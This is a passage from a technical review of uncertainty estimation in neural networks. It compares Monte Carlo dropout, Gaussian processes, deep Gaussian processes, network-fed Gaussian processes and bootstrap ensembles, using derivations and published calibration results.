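The simplest possible case shows what the spread measures. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ predicts $\theta x$. Dropout multiplies the prediction by zero with probability $p$ and by $1/(1-p)$ otherwise, a factor that keeps the average at $\theta x$. The variance across passes is

$$\theta^2x^2\left[\frac{1-p}{(1-p)^2}-1\right]=\theta^2x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

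This formula does not include the number of examples, so more data can change the spread only by changing $\theta$, which settles at a fixed value as data accumulate. With $p=0.5$, the standard deviation equals the size of the prediction, however many examples the model was trained on. With $p=0.1$, it is a third of that. Jain and Bates used a rate of 0.5 when they found dropout estimates about ten times as large as those from their influence functions. For fixed parameters, a rate of 0.1 would give one ninth of the variance under this formula, so the size of the gap they found depended heavily on the dropout rate.

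The architecture affects the width of the intervals as much as the dropout rate $p$ does. Suppose $K$ units all carry the same input $x$, and their contributions add up to $\theta x$. Under squared loss, dropout adds the variance of the passes to the training error. This variance is smallest when every unit contributes equally, and it is then $\theta^2x^2p/\{(1-p)K\}$. With $p=0.5$, increasing the number of units from 1 to 100 reduces the standard deviation from 100% of the prediction to 10%, even though the data are the same.

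Dropout can therefore produce too little spread as well as too much. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) compares it with a bootstrap on a small regression task and finds that dropout's predictions cluster tightly around their mean. The paper's explanation is that dropout only makes local changes to a single fitted network, whereas bootstrap runs can reach different fits.

### Osband's criticism

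Ian Osband criticised the Bayesian reading of dropout in a 2016 workshop paper. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) restate the criticism as a lemma in their paper on randomised prior functions. If the training objective is an average loss plus a fixed penalty, duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the objective, and therefore the dropout distribution, unchanged.

Listing the hospital's admissions twice adds no information, so invariance to copies is not itself a fault. But the one-parameter model behaves the same way when the new data are genuine. Keeping a Bayesian prior fixed means weakening the penalty as data accumulate. This removes the exact invariance, but the spread still doesn't shrink to zero if $p$ is fixed.

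The problem is most visible in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn rewards and should explore less as it learns more. Gal and Ghahramani trained a simulated agent that chose each action from a single random dropout pass. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that usually took its best-known action and occasionally a random one. After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent seemed to stop improving, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to the random moves it was still making. The spread that had helped it explore when real uncertainty was high became a handicap once it had plenty of data.

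Osband and colleagues used a harder test of exploration, a game in which only one long sequence of moves earns the reward and each earlier step toward it carries a small penalty. Dropout performed poorly. Bootstrap ensembles did better than purely random exploration, but only those with random prior functions could solve the longest versions. The other methods can settle on predicting zero before they have found a reward.

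### Learning the dropout rate

The usual reply to Osband is that $p$ should be learned. Searching over rates is costly, because trying five values in each of six layers already means 15,625 combinations. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, instead adjust the rates by gradient descent during training. Their objective is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\omega)+\frac1n\sum_j\left[\frac{1-p_j}{2s^2}\|M_j\|^2-K_jH(p_j)\right],$$

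where $p_j$ is the rate in layer $j$, $K_j$ is the number of units that it can silence, and $H(p_j)$ is the entropy of one on–off switch. The entropy is largest at $p=0.5$, so the last term pulls the rates towards one half, and more strongly in wide layers. The factor $1/n$ weakens this pull as data accumulate.

Gradient descent needs a derivative with respect to $p$, and a switch that is either on or off has none. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation,

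$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\Bigl[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Bigr]\right),$$

where $u$ is a uniform random number, $t$ is a small constant, and a value of 1 means that the unit is silenced. With $p=0.1$ and $t=0.1$, a $u$ of 0.5 gives practically 0 and a $u$ of 0.95 gives 0.999. Only values of $u$ close to 0.9 give anything in between.

Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the data grew, the epistemic standard deviation fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.3 with the parameters held fixed would reduce the one-parameter standard deviation by only about a third, whereas the same thousandfold increase in data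 reduces the posterior standard deviation of a line's slope by a factor of about 32.

The objective can also err in the opposite direction. *Deep Insights* solves it exactly for linear regression, and with one parameter the solution is simple enough to compare with the true posterior. Suppose that every input is 1, the outcomes average 0.5, and the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the prediction is then:

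| Examples | Exact posterior | Dropout, $p=0.5$ | Dropout, learned $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.000 |

With a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the approximate posterior never shrinks, but learning the rate makes it collapse. In this example, the approximation allows the parameter only two values, one of which is zero. Once the data rule out zero, the best approximation puts nearly all its probability on the other value, although the true posterior still has some width around it. A wide layer has many more combinations of dropped units, so its spread does not necessarily collapse in this way.

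Osband and colleagues accept that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation in large samples, but note that this doesn't guarantee how large the error is or how fast it falls. In *Deep Insights*, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers at several dropout rates and checked whether the rate with the best variational objective also predicted best. It broadly did when he assumed a noise precision $\tau$ of 20 or 50. With a precision of 10, the objective was best at a rate of 0.5, although the network without dropout had a better test log-likelihood. He suggests, as one possible explanation, that the prior dominates when a network is large relative to its data.

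### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A single overall scale, such as a dropout rate, can't correct a spread that has the wrong shape. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is unavoidable in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Unit $k$ outputs $\max(0,a_k(x))$, where $a_k$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and $v_k$ is the parameter that carries this output to the prediction. If dropout silences hidden units but not inputs, the variance of the prediction is

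$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_k\mathrm{Var}(v_k)\,\max\bigl(0,a_k(x)\bigr)^2+\text{constant}.$$

Each squared term is zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so it is convex, and the sum is convex too. On a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both $x=-1$ and $x=1$, it can't exceed 0.1 anywhere between them, even if all the data lie near those two points. Changing the optimiser, prior or dropout rate cannot remove this limit.

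The true posterior has no such restriction. Foong and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of data and computed two reference answers, one from a long Markov chain and the other from the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. The two almost coincided, and both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while dropout gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than at the data.

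In principle, deeper networks avoid this restriction. A dropout network with two hidden layers can produce any continuous mean and variance with the right parameters, but training does not find them. In networks of various depths, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Starting from parameters that gave the right variance did not help, because further training under the variational objective made the variance wrong again. The objective is therefore at least partly responsible for the error.

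These comparisons judge methods against a Bayesian posterior, whose prior a user may not share. Foong and colleagues also ran a practical test that needs no reference posterior, using 11,934 records of ship propulsion with 14 inputs each. They started with five labelled records and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the record with the highest predictive variance. If the variances are informative, this should give a lower test error than adding records at random. The table gives the test error on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

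| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen by variance | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, chosen by variance | Gaussian process, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In the shallow network, selecting records by dropout's variance tripled the error, because the method kept choosing from clusters it had already sampled heavily and missed others entirely. In deeper networks, it made little difference. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had seen such methods fail on it, so the table shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is. They expect the problem to matter most in regression with few inputs, where new cases often fall between old ones.

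The type of unit largely determines how the spread of a dropout network's predictions changes beyond the range of the data. Gal and Ghahramani trained dropout networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extended the predictions past the end of the record. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. The spread increased with distance from the data for ReLU units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose output levels off. A user who wants a warning far from the data therefore has to choose the units with that in mind.

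### Gaussian processes

The Gaussian process in these comparisons is a prior over functions instead of parameters. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a covariance function $k(x,x')$ states how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A common choice is

$$k(x,x')=a^2\exp\left\{-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right\},$$

which makes the function smooth over distances of about $\ell$ and gives its values a prior standard deviation of $a$. With a prior mean of zero and noise variance $\sigma^2$, conditioning on the training targets $y$ gives a normal distribution for the function at a new input, with

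$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x.$$

Here $K$ holds the covariances between the training inputs, and $k_x$ the covariances between the new input and each training input.

Take a single observation of 2 at $x=0$, with $a=\ell=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$:

| New input | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
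| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The uncertainty is small at the observation and returns to its prior value a few length scales away. A second observation at $x=0$ would lower the standard deviation there to 0.33. Unlike dropout's spread, the spread from this formula shrinks at the right rate and grows both between clusters and beyond the data. The formula is exact only if the covariance function is right. Once that function is fixed, the variance depends on the inputs but not on the targets, so surprising outcomes don't widen the intervals.

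Two drawbacks have kept Gaussian processes from replacing neural networks. Solving the equations for $n$ examples takes time proportional to $n^3$, so ten times as many examples take a thousand times as long. The standard covariance functions also assume the same smoothness everywhere, which is a poor fit for functions with sudden jumps and for inputs such as images, where the distance between pixel values is a weak measure of similarity.

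### Stacking Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process keeps the prior over functions but feeds the output of one process into the next:

$$y=f_L\bigl(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_1(x))\bigr)+\text{noise}.$$

The whole function changes quickly where $f_1$ is steep and hardly changes where $f_1$ is flat. It can therefore be smooth in one region and abrupt in another, even though every layer has the same smoothness throughout. *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2014) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, the slopes of such functions have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so very steep stretches are more common than in a single Gaussian process.

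Stacking makes the posterior much harder to compute, since the inner layers' values are unknown and enter the outer layers' covariance functions nonlinearly. Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, solve this with a variational approximation in three steps:

1. Give each layer a small set of artificial inputs, called inducing points, and treat the layer's values there as extra unknowns. They summarise the layer's function.
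2. Approximate the posterior by a distribution that treats the layers as independent of one another, apart from the link through each layer's own function.
3. Adjust this distribution to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. The terms that have no formula cancel, so the computer can evaluate the bound exactly.

The bound also helps to choose the number of layers. On 150 images of handwritten digits, the bound was best with five layers, the most that Damianou and Lawrence tried. But the method stores an approximate distribution for every training example in every hidden layer, and the survey *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) points out that the amount it stores grows in proportion to the data. With 60,000 images and ten hidden dimensions, one layer needs 600,000 means, plus variances.

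Salimbeni and Deisenroth removed this burden in 2017 by sampling. For each training example, their method draws a value from the first layer's normal distribution, passes it to the second layer, and repeats this until the output. The samples estimate the bound, which can be improved using small batches of examples, as in ordinary network training. Predictions for a new input use the same procedure, and their distribution can be skewed or have two peaks, unlike that of a single Gaussian process.

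The approximation may lose much of the uncertainty that justified using the model. Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes*, show that treating the layers as independent makes them collapse to nearly deterministic transformations. Suppose the last layer has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a slope of 3 at its input, and the input has a standard deviation of 0.3. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4^2+(3\times0.3)^2}\approx0.98$. If the earlier layer has collapsed, the total is only 0.4. They also examine approximations that let the layers depend on one another, all of which have limitations.

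Gal and Ghahramani derive Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process whose covariance functions have finitely many components. This does not make the two methods interchangeable, because an approximation can target the right posterior and still be off by a factor of ten, as the experiments of Foong and colleagues show.

### A network in front of a Gaussian process

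Lopes and colleagues compare the WBB with "deep Gaussian processes", but the paper they cite is about a different model. In *Deep Learning Gaussian Processes For Computer Models with Heteroskedastic and High-Dimensional Outputs*, Schultz and Sokolov (2020) use an ordinary neural network $\phi$ to turn the input into a few features. Each feature feeds its own Gaussian process, and the outputs are weighted sums of these processes plus noise. Researchers usually call this deep kernel learning, because the network changes the covariance function to $k(\phi(x),\phi(x'))$.

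The network is deterministic and always returns the same features for a given input. Its parameters count as known once training ends, so all the epistemic uncertainty comes from the Gaussian processes on top. In the calculation above, the model would give 0.4 instead of 0.98. This is by design, although a collapsed deep Gaussian process gives much the same result by accident. The benefit is that the exact formulas for the mean and variance still apply, with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$.

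Schultz and Sokolov designed the model for computer simulations whose noise varies with the inputs. Their first example is a standard dataset of 133 acceleration measurements from simulated motorcycle crashes. The acceleration is steady at first, then swings violently, then settles. Their model followed the abrupt drop about 15 time units into the crash more closely than a Gaussian process with varying noise, whose curve was smoother. Over 300 random splits into training and test data, it scored as follows:

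| Model | Normalised squared error | Negative log predictive density |
|---|---|---|
| Network feeding Gaussian processes | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 0.26 | 4.59 |
| Gaussian processes with varying noise | 0.26 to 0.28 | 4.26 to 4.32 |

The model's large advantage in the second column is probably mostly a difference in units rather than a better predictive distribution. The competing models' scores come from earlier work. Dividing all the outcomes by a constant $c$ lowers this score by $\log c$ without improving any forecast, and a $c$ between 36 and 50 would produce the whole gap. A real gain of that size would mean that the model typically gave the observed values about 36 times as much probability density as its closest competitor did, which is hard to reconcile with such a modest reduction in squared error. The squared errors don't depend on the units, and the model's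 advantage on them is small relative to the variation between splits.

The second example is a simulated Ebola epidemic. The simulator has five inputs, such as the probability of transmission and the delay before hospitals intervene, and returns the cumulative number of infections over 56 weeks. The data came from 100 runs of each of 100 scenarios. Because runs of the same scenario could diverge sharply, Schultz and Sokolov summarised each scenario by five quantile curves and gave the model the quantile as a sixth input. They then predicted the curves for three scenarios held out of training.

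Their 90% intervals were tighter than those of an earlier study, especially in the first 20 weeks, and mostly contained or closely followed the true curves. They missed the shape of one curve and underestimated some early counts. Schultz and Sokolov do not report coverage for either example, and three held-out scenarios could not have established it anyway, because the weeks of one epidemic are far from independent. The plots show that the model is flexible enough to follow sudden changes, but not that its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

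The variance at a new input is particularly worth checking because it depends on how far the input's features are from the training features, and the network may give very different inputs nearly the same features. Suppose a single ReLU unit, $\phi(x)=\max(0,x)$, feeds the Gaussian process from the worked example. The input −100 has the same feature as the observation at 0, so the model's standard deviation there is 0.45, compared with 1.00 without the network.

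The usual training objective encourages such compression. With $C=K+\sigma^2I$, it is the log probability of the targets,

$$-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}C^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log|C|-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalises flexible models, which is supposed to prevent overfitting. But if training can also rescale all of $C$, the best scale always makes the first term equal to $-n/2$. The network can then improve the objective only by reducing the determinant $|C|$. One way a flexible network can do this is by moving the training examples' features closer together, which makes the examples more strongly correlated and also lowers the reported variance. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk found in 2021 that learned-feature models of this kind can overfit and become overconfident, even though a Gaussian process makes the final prediction.

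### The methods compared

The WBB, deep ensembles and dropout all create randomness outside the model and measure how the predictions change. Both Gaussian-process designs calculate uncertainty from a stated prior, although approximate training or a deterministic network can remove part of that uncertainty.

| Method | Source of randomness | Training runs | As data grow | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
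| WBB | Observation weights, and usually the seed | One per draw | In small smooth models, the standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt n$; in large networks, the weights may have little effect | Depends on how the fitted networks extrapolate |
| Deep ensemble | The seed | One per member | Disagreement may persist even with unlimited data | Depends on the starting parameters and the architecture |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Randomly silenced units | One, plus any search for the dropout rate | With a fixed rate, the spread need not shrink to zero; with a learned rate, it can shrink too slowly or too fast | Grows with ReLU units, stays bounded with tanh units, and is often too small between clusters |
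| Deep Gaussian process | Approximate posterior over the function in every layer | One | Shrinks near the data | Returns towards the prior, but the inner layers may lose their uncertainty in training |
| Network feeding a Gaussian process | Posterior over the final function only | One | Shrinks near the training features | Grows only if the network gives the new input unfamiliar features |

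## Measured calibration of these methods

Only a test against outcomes can show whether a method's probabilities and intervals are right, though theory suggests how the spread of its predictions should change with more data or unfamiliar inputs. Published tests often disagree, partly because researchers set them up differently.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers comparing these methods should use the same network architecture for each and put the same effort into tuning each method's settings. If they tune the width of only one method's intervals on validation data, they are partly measuring the effect of the tuning.

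A fair test also needs many datasets. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that average coverage on a single test set is easy to tune and can hide large errors. Suppose 80% intervals always contain the truth for half of the inputs, but only 60% of the time for the other half. Their average coverage is 80%, although coverage is wrong at every input. To catch this, Sluijterman and colleagues simulate 100 datasets from a known function, calculate the coverage at each input separately, and average its squared distance from 80%. Intervals with 80% coverage at every input score 0, the intervals in the example score 0.04, and intervals that never contain the truth score 0.64.

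The intervals must also be checked against the quantity they are meant to contain. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) builds 95% intervals from quantiles of the predictions of 40 networks, or of 200 dropout passes, and counts how often they contain the observed outcome. Unless the predictions include outcome noise, such intervals will miss too many outcomes, however good the method is.

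For classifiers, a known truth reveals errors that ECE misses. *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (2023) uses artificial points from two clusters, so the true class probability is available everywhere. It builds 90% intervals for that probability from 100 draws:

| Method | Coverage (standard error) | Mean width | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
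| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 (0.08) | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The bootstrap's coverage is within one standard error of 0.90 and dropout's is almost three standard errors below it, yet their ECEs are equal. A deep ensemble's coverage was also far too low, and its ECE was similar. ECE is calculated from the average of the draws, so an average of 0.70 has the same effect on it whether the draws range from 0.69 to 0.71 or from 0.50 to 0.90.

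Finally, the test should include inputs unlike the training data. Ideally the intervals become wider there and their coverage stays high.

### A noisy sine curve

*Ribbon* compares bootstrap retraining, dropout, a deep ensemble and full Bayesian sampling on the same small network. The outcomes follow $\sin(x)$ plus noise, whose standard deviation rises from 0.05 in the middle of the training range to 0.19 at its ends, $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The network has tanh units and only 31 parameters. Over ten fresh training sets, the paper measures how often 90% bands contain the true curve, first within the training range and then between 4 and 6:

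| Method | Within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Bootstrap retraining | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ribbon | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Full Bayesian sampling | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The Laplace approximation is a normal distribution centred on the fitted parameters, whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. The bootstrap in this table resamples examples with replacement.

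Ribbon comes closest to 90% overall, but it had an advantage over the bootstrap and the ensemble because its width could be tuned through the Dirichlet concentration $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, Ribbon approximates refitting under random weights, so an accurate approximation would probably have had coverage closer to the bootstrap's 0.74. The paper does not report the value of $\alpha$ it used or make clear whether the tuning relied on noisy outcomes or on the true curve, which is available only in a simulation.

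By a rough calculation, Ribbon's tuned width could explain all of its advantage over the Laplace approximation and most of its advantage over the bootstrap. If the errors are normal, making the Laplace bands 42% wider would raise their coverage to 0.90 within the training range and 0.89 outside it. Making the bootstrap bands 46% wider would give coverage of 0.90 within the range and 0.79 outside it.

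The deep ensemble's bands would have to be about seven times as wide to reach 90% coverage within the training range. Its members shared one training set, and such small networks apparently learned similar functions from different seeds. *Ribbon* warns against treating this as a general failure of ensembles. It also doesn't report how many networks the ensemble contained, which affects how well their quantiles can be estimated.

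Coverage outside the training range depends on what the true curve does there. If the curve became flat beyond $\pi$, the training data and the bands would be the same, but the coverage could be very different. Dropout's zero coverage in all ten trials is a good reason not to trust its extrapolations in this setting. Ribbon's coverage of 0.86 may not hold for other functions.

### Conflicting results for the ordinary bootstrap

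Sluijterman and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking for the bootstrap and deep ensembles. They built eight simulations from real datasets and trained networks with three hidden layers. The table uses the score described earlier to show how far the coverage of 80% intervals for the function was from 80%. Lower scores are better. Concrete dropout is the version of dropout that learns its rates.

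| Simulation | Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles | Deep ensemble | Ordinary bootstrap | Concrete dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.078 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.078 |
| Concrete strength | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Energy use | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| Robot arm | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Power plant | 0.085 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
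| Yacht resistance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wine quality | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.086 | 0.26 |

The ordinary bootstrap was worse than the deep ensemble in all eight simulations. Intervals that are too wide can score at most 0.04, so the bootstrap intervals must have missed the truth too often, even though in six simulations they were wider on average than the ensemble's. Part of the reason is that the bootstrap predicts less accurately. Resampling leaves examples out, and the bootstrap's prediction errors were often about 20% larger than the ensemble's.

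That does not seem enough to explain the bootstrap's robot-arm result. Its score of 0.62 means that its intervals almost never contained the truth, but they were only about 14% narrower than those of the ensemble, which scored 0.006. The bootstrap baseline may therefore contain a mistake. Concrete dropout's score of 0.51 in the same simulation is easier to explain, because its intervals were only about a sixth as wide as the ensemble's.

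These results and the sine test give no consistent ranking of the bootstrap against deep ensembles. Neither includes networks retrained with the WBB's positive weights, which should reduce accuracy less than resampling does.

### House prices and shared noise

The second benchmark in *Ribbon* is predicting California house prices, again with a small network. The 90% intervals are for the price itself, so they include noise. The shifted group contains the test examples farthest from the average training input, after allowing for correlations between the input features.

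| Method | Coverage, typical inputs | Coverage, all | Coverage, shifted inputs | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | 91.8% | 91.4% | 89.6% | 0.357 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 0.393 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0.359 |
| Laplace approximation | 92.0% | 95.8% | 99.2% | 0.423 |

This test barely distinguishes the first three methods, which all appear equally well calibrated. Each estimates one constant noise variance from the training residuals and adds it to its epistemic variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the correct epistemic standard deviation is 0.1. A method that estimates the epistemic standard deviation as 0 would still achieve 89.5% coverage, and one that estimates it as 0.2 would achieve 91.3%.

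The power-plant simulation of Sluijterman and colleagues shows the same effect. Concrete dropout's intervals for the function were about a third as wide as the deep ensemble's, but its prediction intervals were only 5% narrower. Both methods scored close to perfect on prediction intervals (0.002 and 0.001) but worse on intervals for the function (0.36 and 0.12). Good coverage of noisy outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the spread between draws is right.

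The ensemble's poor CRPS probably reflects weaker networks or a worse noise estimate. The CRPS of an averaged predictive distribution cannot be worse than the average CRPS of its members, so if the ensemble's members had been as good as the single network behind Ribbon, the ensemble should have scored about as well or better. *Ribbon* cautions that this comparison mixes the quality of the uncertainty estimates with the quality of the fitted networks.

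The Laplace figures are inconsistent with those for the other methods. Overall coverage of 95.8% would require about 53% of the test examples to be in the shifted group, but the other rows imply about 18%. According to the paper, all methods used the same data split, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

### Class probabilities on handwritten digits

For the third benchmark, *Ribbon* deliberately uses a small convolutional network with little training on the MNIST digits:

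| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.4% | 0.242 | 0.130 | 0.538 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.7% | 0.203 | 0.098 | 0.458 |
| Laplace approximation | 85.9% | 0.220 | 0.079 | 0.486 |
| Ribbon | 85.8% | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.487 |

Ribbon has a lower ECE than the ensemble, but the ensemble is more accurate and does better on both proper scores. Underconfidence could explain this. A network with little training may be right more often than its predicted probabilities imply, and averaging several networks usually lowers confidence while raising accuracy. The ensemble's ECE would then get worse as its predictions improved. These figures cannot confirm the explanation, because ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

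Ribbon and the Laplace approximation gave practically identical results here. Tuning $\alpha$ for the Brier score, ECE or log-likelihood also made almost no difference, with ECE between 0.0795 and 0.0799. Using the sandwich covariance to allow for a wrong model did not improve calibration in this test.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* compares dropout with a linear approximation to the Bayesian bootstrap on MNIST. The approximation was slightly less accurate than dropout (82.1% against 84.4%), but it had a lower Brier score, 0.298, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its predictions took 180 seconds, compared with 20 for dropout.

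Neither MNIST test includes networks fully retrained on reweighted data, and both use unusually weak classifiers. An undertrained network's calibration errors may differ from those of a network that fits its training set almost perfectly.

### NeuBoots on photographs

The NeuBoots experiments use much larger networks. Shin and colleagues' regression simulation used three hidden layers of 500 units. NeuBoots's 95% bands covered the known function about 95% of the time across the range of inputs. Coverage for dropout varied and sometimes fell below 70%.

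They then measured calibration on CIFAR-100 with two standard image networks, ResNet-110 and DenseNet-100. Each sampling method made five predictions per image. In the table, NLL is negative log-likelihood on the paper's scale, and lower numbers are better throughout.

| Method | ResNet ECE | ResNet NLL | DenseNet ECE | DenseNet NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 16.4% | 14.2 | 12.4% | 10.9 |
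| Monte Carlo dropout | 13.7% | 13.2 | 9.5% | 10.2 |
| Deep ensemble, Brier loss | 27.3% | 18.7 | 6.7% | 9.7 |
| Deep ensemble, cross-entropy | 4.7% | 7.1 | 4.7% | 7.1 |
| NeuBoots | 8.1% | 15.7 | 2.4% | 11.6 |

On DenseNet, NeuBoots has the lowest ECE but the highest negative log-likelihood. This can happen when a method's average confidence is about right but it gives very low probabilities to the correct class on some images. Such cases barely affect ECE but greatly increase negative log-likelihood. On this evidence, the cross-entropy ensemble is the better choice for a user who cares about rare, confident mistakes.

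A comparison with an ensemble is hard to interpret without knowing how the ensemble was trained. One of the two ensembles used the Brier loss and adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs to make a network more robust. On ResNet, its ECE was nearly six times that of the ensemble trained with cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, again with both networks, NeuBoots had the lowest ECE in three of the four comparisons. The deep ensemble had the lowest negative log-likelihood in all four. The results have no error bars, and one row appears to contain a copying mistake, because a single DenseNet has the same ECE, negative log-likelihood and Brier score on house numbers as on CIFAR-10, even though its error rates differ.

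Shin and colleagues also tested image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the ECE was 6.0% to 6.1% for NeuBoots, 6.5% to 6.6% for dropout and 11.5% to 12.4% for the cross-entropy ensemble. The ranking was less consistent on three-dimensional images of cells. With one network, the cross-entropy ensemble had the lowest ECE, at 0.9%, compared with 1.7% for NeuBoots. With another, NeuBoots and dropout were both close to 0.6%.

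Using only five draws may have put NeuBoots at a disadvantage, since it can produce more with almost no extra computation. On rotated digits, more draws reduced its ECE from 15.0% to 3.0%. The calibration tables for CIFAR and house numbers omit the ordinary bootstrap, so they don't show whether NeuBoots reproduces the calibration of real refits.

### Bootstrap-trained networks in particle physics

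Good coverage has also come from a method that uses bootstrap-trained networks in a different way. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, estimate how much more probable an observation is under one distribution than under another. They train $M$ networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$ on separate bootstrap resamples, then fit

$$\log r(x)=c_0+c_1f_1(x)+\cdots+c_Mf_M(x)$$

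to fresh data. The paper calls the coefficients $c_i$ "weights", but they multiply the networks' outputs, not the losses on training examples.

The networks stay fixed while the coefficients are fitted, so the final step has only $M+1$ unknowns. This makes the sandwich covariance much easier to justify than it would be for a whole network, but some combination of the networks must still match the true ratio closely.

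Benevedes and Thaler tested the method on two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, for which the true log ratio is $0.2x$. They trained the networks ten times and fitted the coefficients 300 times for each training. With a few networks, the intervals contained the true value too rarely, but with 16, coverage was close to nominal.

Their second test used simulated jets, sprays of particles that start from a quark or a gluon. The true ratio is unknown for these jets, so they checked intervals for the share of quark jets in a mixture. Reliable coverage required 32 networks trained on bootstrap resamples. Dividing the 20,000 training jets into 32 separate groups worked clearly less well, probably because 625 jets are too few to train a good network.

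A plain average of the bootstrap-trained networks gave biased estimates and intervals that contained the true value too rarely. Those intervals left out uncertainty about the ratio, so the experiment does not show how intervals based on the networks' spread would have performed. The good coverage comes from the fitted coefficients and their covariance, while the bootstrap supplies a varied set of networks to combine, so that coverage is not evidence that the spread of WBB draws is calibrated.

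### Behaviour under distribution shift

Much of the case for deep ensembles under distribution shift goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019). *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) summarises the earlier paper as showing that deep ensembles are less overconfident on shifted data than other methods.

Shin and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR images with distortions such as blur and noise at five levels of severity. The deep ensemble did best in most cases, ahead of NeuBoots.

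A separate test measured how well each method could recognise images from a different dataset. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, NeuBoots rejected 89% of the house-number photographs, compared with 51% for dropout and 57% for the better ensemble. But the NeuBoots detector was a logistic regression trained on part of the test data to separate the two datasets. Users rarely have examples of the shifted data in advance, so this result is probably optimistic.

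The artificial two-cluster test gives more direct evidence about the bootstrap. Away from the training data, uncertainty grew more slowly for the deep ensemble and dropout than for the other networks, and the bootstrap's uncertainty looked similar to that of Markov chain sampling. The test had only two inputs and two classes, so it is weak evidence about performance on photographs or medical records. On the sine curve, the bootstrap's intervals had lower coverage outside the training range than within it.

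Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their intervals assume that the networks are right on average, and this assumption is likely to fail where there are few training examples. Intervals that widen with distance from the training data may still be a useful warning, but the widening does not make their stated coverage correct.

### Can one larger network replace an ensemble?

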